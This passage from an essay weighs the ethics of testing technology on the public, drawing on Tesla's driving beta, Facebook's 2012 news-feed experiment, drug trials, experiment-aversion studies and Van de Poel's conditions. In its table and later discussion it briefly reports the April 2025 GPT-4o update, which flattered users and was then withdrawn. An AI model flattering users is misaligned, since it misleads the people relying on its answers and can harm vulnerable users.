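| Volunteer in a driving beta | Yes, apart from faults nobody has found yet | Yes | Yes, by switching the system off |
| Chatbot user who gets an unannounced update | No | Only by giving up the product | Only after noticing a change |
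| Pedestrian near a beta car | No | No | Only by avoiding the road |

Tesla's early testers were the closest to research volunteers, since they asked to join and, from September 2021, had to agree to let the company score their driving (Covering Companies, 2021). Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* also quotes Musk warning drivers that version 9 would have "unknown issues" and asking them to "please be paranoid".

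Researchers can't disclose faults that nobody has found, so the Common Rule lets them tell participants that a study may involve unforeseeable risks. When appropriate, they must also promise to share important findings that might change a participant's mind about continuing. Tesla's volunteers get much less. Tesla redacts its public crash reports, so owners can't check whether other people have crashed while using the release now in their car. The name "Full Self-Driving" may also have led some drivers to overestimate the system, which weakens their consent even if they read every warning.

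Bryan Reimer, a vehicle automation researcher at MIT, told Consumer Reports that other road users don't know they are near a test vehicle "and have not consented to take on this risk". Using professional testers may reduce the risk to bystanders, but it doesn't eliminate it or mean they have consented. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street near Phoenix, and investigators found that the person Uber employed to watch the car had been distracted.

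Beta tests of driving software also raise a problem of justice. Tesla owners paid up to $10,000 for the software and got to use it. A cyclist who will never own a Tesla shares the risk, and benefits only if the testing eventually makes the roads safer.

### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 users

Users who get a change without notice have usually accepted terms of service that allow it. The best-known attempt to treat such terms as informed consent is a week-long Facebook experiment from January 2012, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

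The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative ones. But an average this small does not prove that nobody was badly affected. The drop in positive words could have come from everyone changing very slightly, or from one person in 50 who almost stopped using positive words while the other 49 did not change.

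Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined the site. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out, but acknowledged that, as a private company, it did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review programme did not apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

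The policy did not meet the Belmont standard for informed consent. Someone who accepts general terms when opening an account knows nothing about an experiment that researchers design years later, and so can't decline it. A better defence would have been that the study qualified for a waiver of consent. The risk was probably low, and telling people in advance that Facebook was manipulating their feeds would have changed how they reacted. Under the Common Rule, though, Facebook would have had to persuade an independent board of this before the experiment began. The board could also have required Facebook to tell the participants afterwards.

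Most platform experiments are less sensitive. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users in A/B tests on social media are not asked for consent and rarely learn of the test, but that the risk is usually minimal because most such tests compare messages or formats. Asking a million people to consent to a new button would waste their time. But a developer can't assume in advance that changing how a chatbot responds to someone in despair carries minimal risk.

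### What betas borrow from drug trials

Staged rollouts resemble the way drugs reach the market. A drug company usually begins with a few dozen people, moves on to hundreds and then thousands, compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and continues to monitor it after approval. Even the larger trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none develops a certain side effect, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million later patients. Regulators, like AI developers, therefore accept that some evidence will come from public use.

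Drug trials and AI betas differ mainly in who controls the early stages. A drug company has to write down its plan, get a review board to approve it, obtain participants' consent and show the results to a regulator before it can sell the drug. A board under the Common Rule can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. An AI developer usually decides alone when to expand a release from 1% of users to everyone, and the executives making that decision may also be watching a competitor's launch.

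Many medical trials also need a much longer follow-up than A/B tests in the technology industry, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*. The longer follow-up can reveal slow harms, such as dependence, that a short test misses. A chatbot may change several times during a test, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same throughout a trial.

In other respects, the standards of drug trials are too strict for software. Unlike most software updates, an experimental drug may do permanent damage to the person taking it. Medicine also relaxes its rules when the risk is low. For example, trials that compare two approved drugs in ordinary practice do not always require informed consent (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). Drug trials also offer little guidance on bystanders, because a drug rarely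 endangers anyone other than the person taking it.

Research on infectious diseases is a closer parallel. In some studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who could then infect other people. US rules set no specific limit on the risk to those other people and do not require their consent, according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026). An expert panel on proposed Zika studies recommended a much stricter standard, under which the risk to people who have not consented should be close to zero. Few driving tests on public roads could meet that standard, and ordinary driving could not meet it either.

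### The argument from consent

The case against testing on bystanders has three steps:

1. Exposing people to an unproven risk for someone else's benefit requires their consent.
2. Bystanders cannot give it.
3. So tests that expose bystanders to an unproven risk are wrong.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is too broad. Steel observes that every driver imposes a tiny risk of death on the pedestrians they pass, without asking them. Suppose that a person slightly endangers pedestrians by driving to work, but staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor collapses onto the neighbour downstairs. If both the pedestrians and the neighbour had a veto, the person would have no permissible option. Van de Poel similarly objects that requiring everyone's consent would let one person block a technology however much it helped everyone else.

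A narrower premise avoids this problem. People may impose risks without individual consent if they follow rules the community has accepted. Pedestrians don't consent to each passing car, but society requires drivers to pass a test, obey speed limits and carry insurance, and most people benefit from the arrangement. A beta is still hard to justify under this premise, because only the human driver has passed a driving test, and the rules may date from a time when nobody expected cars to steer themselves.

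The phrase "for someone else's benefit" also needs qualification. If driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's record on city streets suggests, pedestrians benefit too. But someone injured by a software fault may not be one of the people the technology would have saved. Fewer injuries overall are a good reason for a city to allow the cars, but the company still has obligations to anyone it injures.

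The second premise is harder to dispute. A company cannot identify everyone its cars will pass next month, and even if it could, it could not tell them about faults it hasn't discovered. A label on the car would notify people but not give them a choice. Bystanders can take part in the decision only as members of a community that sets the rules. The argument therefore rules out only those public road tests whose risks exceed what the rules allow, though it also casts doubt on tests the community did not consider when it set them.

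### Is releasing to everyone a worse experiment?

Defenders of public testing reply that a developer who skips the test and releases to everyone also experiments on people, and learns less from it. Meyer and colleagues cite Pearson, an education company that was criticized for randomly assigning schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had given everyone the messages, it would probably have faced no complaints, and more students would have used an inferior version.

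Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people judge an experiment more harshly than the policies it compares. Each participant read that someone had adopted policy A, adopted policy B, or run a randomised experiment to compare the two. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the checklist on doctors' badges, 4.35 to hanging it on posters, and 2.74 to running an experiment to compare the two.

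A scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles produced a smaller difference: 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other, and 28% to the experiment. Consent seems to explain part of the pattern. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

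The statistics are in dispute. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a problem in the analysis. In their own research, people disliked a corporate experiment no more than its worst condition.

The policies' separate ratings can mislead, because someone who objects to either policy has a reason to object to an experiment that uses both. If no one objected to both vehicle policies, 30.5% of people could have objected to at least one, which is more than the 28% who objected to the experiment. In five of the other six non-medical scenarios, the combined objections to the policies also exceed objections to the experiment, and in the sixth they fall short by only 0.3 percentage points. These figures alone therefore do not prove that people dislike experiments as such. Meyer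 and colleagues had anticipated this problem in one medical scenario, which compared two unnamed blood-pressure drugs. Participants had no reason to prefer either drug, yet more of them objected to the experiment than their objections to each drug would explain.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, replied that people can approve of both policies and still object to comparing them. Mazar and colleagues later concluded from seven further studies that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answered that the one study that repeated the original method had reproduced the effect, while the other six had changed the scenarios and questions. Some people probably do object to experiments themselves,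 at least in medical settings, but it is unclear how many do and in which situations.

For AI developers, the ethical point matters more than the size of the effect. If two versions of a chatbot are both acceptable, comparing them on randomly assigned users wrongs nobody more than choosing one by instinct would. That defence does not cover a version that may be unacceptable. Releasing such a version to 1% of users is better than releasing it to everyone, but this would justify the small release only if those were the only two options. The developer could also hold the version back and test it further, for instance by replaying old conversations.

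### What delay costs

Delaying release for further testing can also lead to more deaths, if the new system is safer than what people use now. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated this effect for autonomous cars. It compared a policy that allows the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, in terms of road deaths, with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

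The model projects road deaths over time under each policy and compares the totals. Nobody knows when the cars will reach each level of safety, how quickly people will adopt them or how fast they will improve, so Kalra and Groves varied these things across 500 scenarios in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Introducing the cars earlier saves lives because they replace some human driving sooner and may improve faster through use.

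Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best, and in some cases to over half a million more.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers. About 35,200 people died on US roads in 2015. With autonomous cars driving a tenth of all miles, about 352 deaths a year would be prevented if the cars were 10% safer than human drivers, but about 352 would be added if they were 10% more dangerous. A developer who does not yet know which is true cannot use the prevented deaths to justify the release.

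A developer also couldn't easily prove an improvement of 10%. Under the method behind RAND's earlier mileage estimates, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at that rate it would need nearly 250 years. Showing a 10% reduction in injuries would take about 720 million miles, or three and a half years. A regulator who adopted the 10% policy would therefore have to rely on injuries and less serious crashes.

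The argument from delay is therefore much stronger for some systems than for others. Waymo's injury rate on city streets is so far below the human benchmark that keeping its cars off those streets would very likely cause more injuries. There is no comparable evidence for its freeway service or for Teslas driving alone. Early failures can also cause delays, as Cruise's crash did.

The case for urgency is weaker for chatbots. Releasing an update a week early saves few lives if it only makes answers slightly more pleasant, but it might save some if it corrects bad advice to suicidal users. This gives developers a reason to treat the two kinds of change differently.

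### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel proposes introducing technology gradually, watching what happens and staying able to reverse course, rather than asking whether every affected person has consented. He is responding to the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it.

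Van de Poel therefore derives 16 conditions from principles of medical ethics much like Belmont's. Seven concern avoiding harm, two concern benefits and clear responsibilities, four replace individual consent, and three concern fairness. The table applies seven of the 16 to Tesla's beta in its first years and to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

| Condition | Tesla's driving beta | GPT-4o update |
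|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Doubtful: rivals used private tracks or trained safety drivers | Not met for flattery, which no release test measured |
| Monitoring of data and risks | Detailed recordings, but inconsistent identification of crashes | User ratings, which favoured the harmful version |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Withdrew version 10.3 within hours, but left other risky behaviour in place until recalls | Began restoring the old version four days after the release started |
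| Deliberate scaling up | About 2,000 testers to 160,000 in roughly a year | A small test, then all users in two days |
| Subjects are informed | Drivers were, bystanders were not | No announcement |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | US law required no approval in advance | US law required no approval in advance |
| Subjects can withdraw | Drivers could, bystanders could only avoid the road | Users could leave, if they noticed the change |

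Van de Poel intends each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override. Judging a developer therefore depends on how serious each failure was and how easily it could have been avoided, not on the number of failures. OpenAI could have announced its update and held it at 1% of users for a week with almost no burden on anyone, which makes those failures hard to excuse. Tesla could not have informed every pedestrian. It could have used trained drivers for longer, but that would have been much more expensive and covered far fewer miles.

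The framework's weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgement. One condition requires only that it be "reasonable to expect social benefits", and almost any developer would claim to meet it. A company with a product to launch is also badly placed to judge whether an overriding reason exists. The condition that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment is therefore especially important. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, Van de Poel adds protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks, and compensation for irreversible harm.

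### Substitutes for individual consent

Public authorisation is the most obvious substitute. Steel argues that in a democracy, researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission, because voters can change the law through their representatives. By this reasoning, Waymo and Cruise had San Francisco's permission in August 2023, when a state commission approved their paid services, even though many residents may have disagreed.

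The reasoning is less convincing when legislators have never considered the risk. A state with no law on chatbot updates has not approved them the way it approves a speed limit. Authorisation, like individual consent, also depends on accurate information. California's regulators lacked it until they learned that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and the Dutch public lacks it while the safety review of Tesla's system stays sealed.

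An independent review board could examine a planned release before it starts and suspend it if something goes wrong. The board could ask what the developer expects to learn, who might be hurt, and whether a smaller test would do. To be useful, it would have to consider bystanders, whom the Common Rule largely leaves out. It would also have to work quickly, perhaps by approving routine updates as a group and reserving full review for changes to safeguards or personality.

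Voluntary review tends to be uneven. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (2026) describes interviews with 11 companies that analyse people's voices for signs of illness. Two had sought no ethics review of their own, and three of the other nine had used commercial or central boards, which offer faster approval. A company that can choose and pay its reviewer may choose a lenient one. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (2025) recommends involving the public in decisions about experiments on social media. Ordinary users on a board would have less reason to please the company, though they would need expert help to judge the technical risks.

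Compensation does not prevent an injury, but it makes the developer pay for some of the harm it learns from. It can also give a company a reason to start small and detect faults sooner. If a fault harms one person per million user-days and takes a week to stop, compensation of $100,000 a case would cost the company an average of $7 million for that week with ten million users, but only $7,000 with 10,000. When a study involves more than minimal risk, the Common Rule requires researchers to say whether compensation is available, but not to provide it. Compensation works best for car crashes, where the cause is usually traceable. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year may never be able to prove that the chatbot was responsible, or which version was.

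Local refusal would let a community keep a test away from certain places or times, but giving every community a veto over the whole project would be unworkable. If each of 100 districts had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree is only 0.6%, whereas about 95 would go ahead if each could refuse only for itself. The Austin school district asked Waymo for even less, a pause at school-bus times, and the company declined. Pausing for four hours a day on 180 school days would take up about 8% of the hours in a year, though they include some of the busiest.

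The FDA's rules for emergency medicine offer a middle course. Researchers who want to test a treatment on patients too ill to consent must first consult the community where the study will take place. According to Steel, they have to consider what people tell them but don't have to comply. A similar duty would have required Waymo to answer the district's concerns before continuing, although the company could still have refused to act on them. A binding right to refuse is easier to defend when the danger is serious, the people at risk are children and the restriction is narrow.

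No neighbourhood can refuse a chatbot update. The nearest equivalent is to let users postpone the update, as CrowdStrike now lets its customers postpone new security content. This would give cautious users some control, but it would not help the owner of a website that someone else's AI agent visits.
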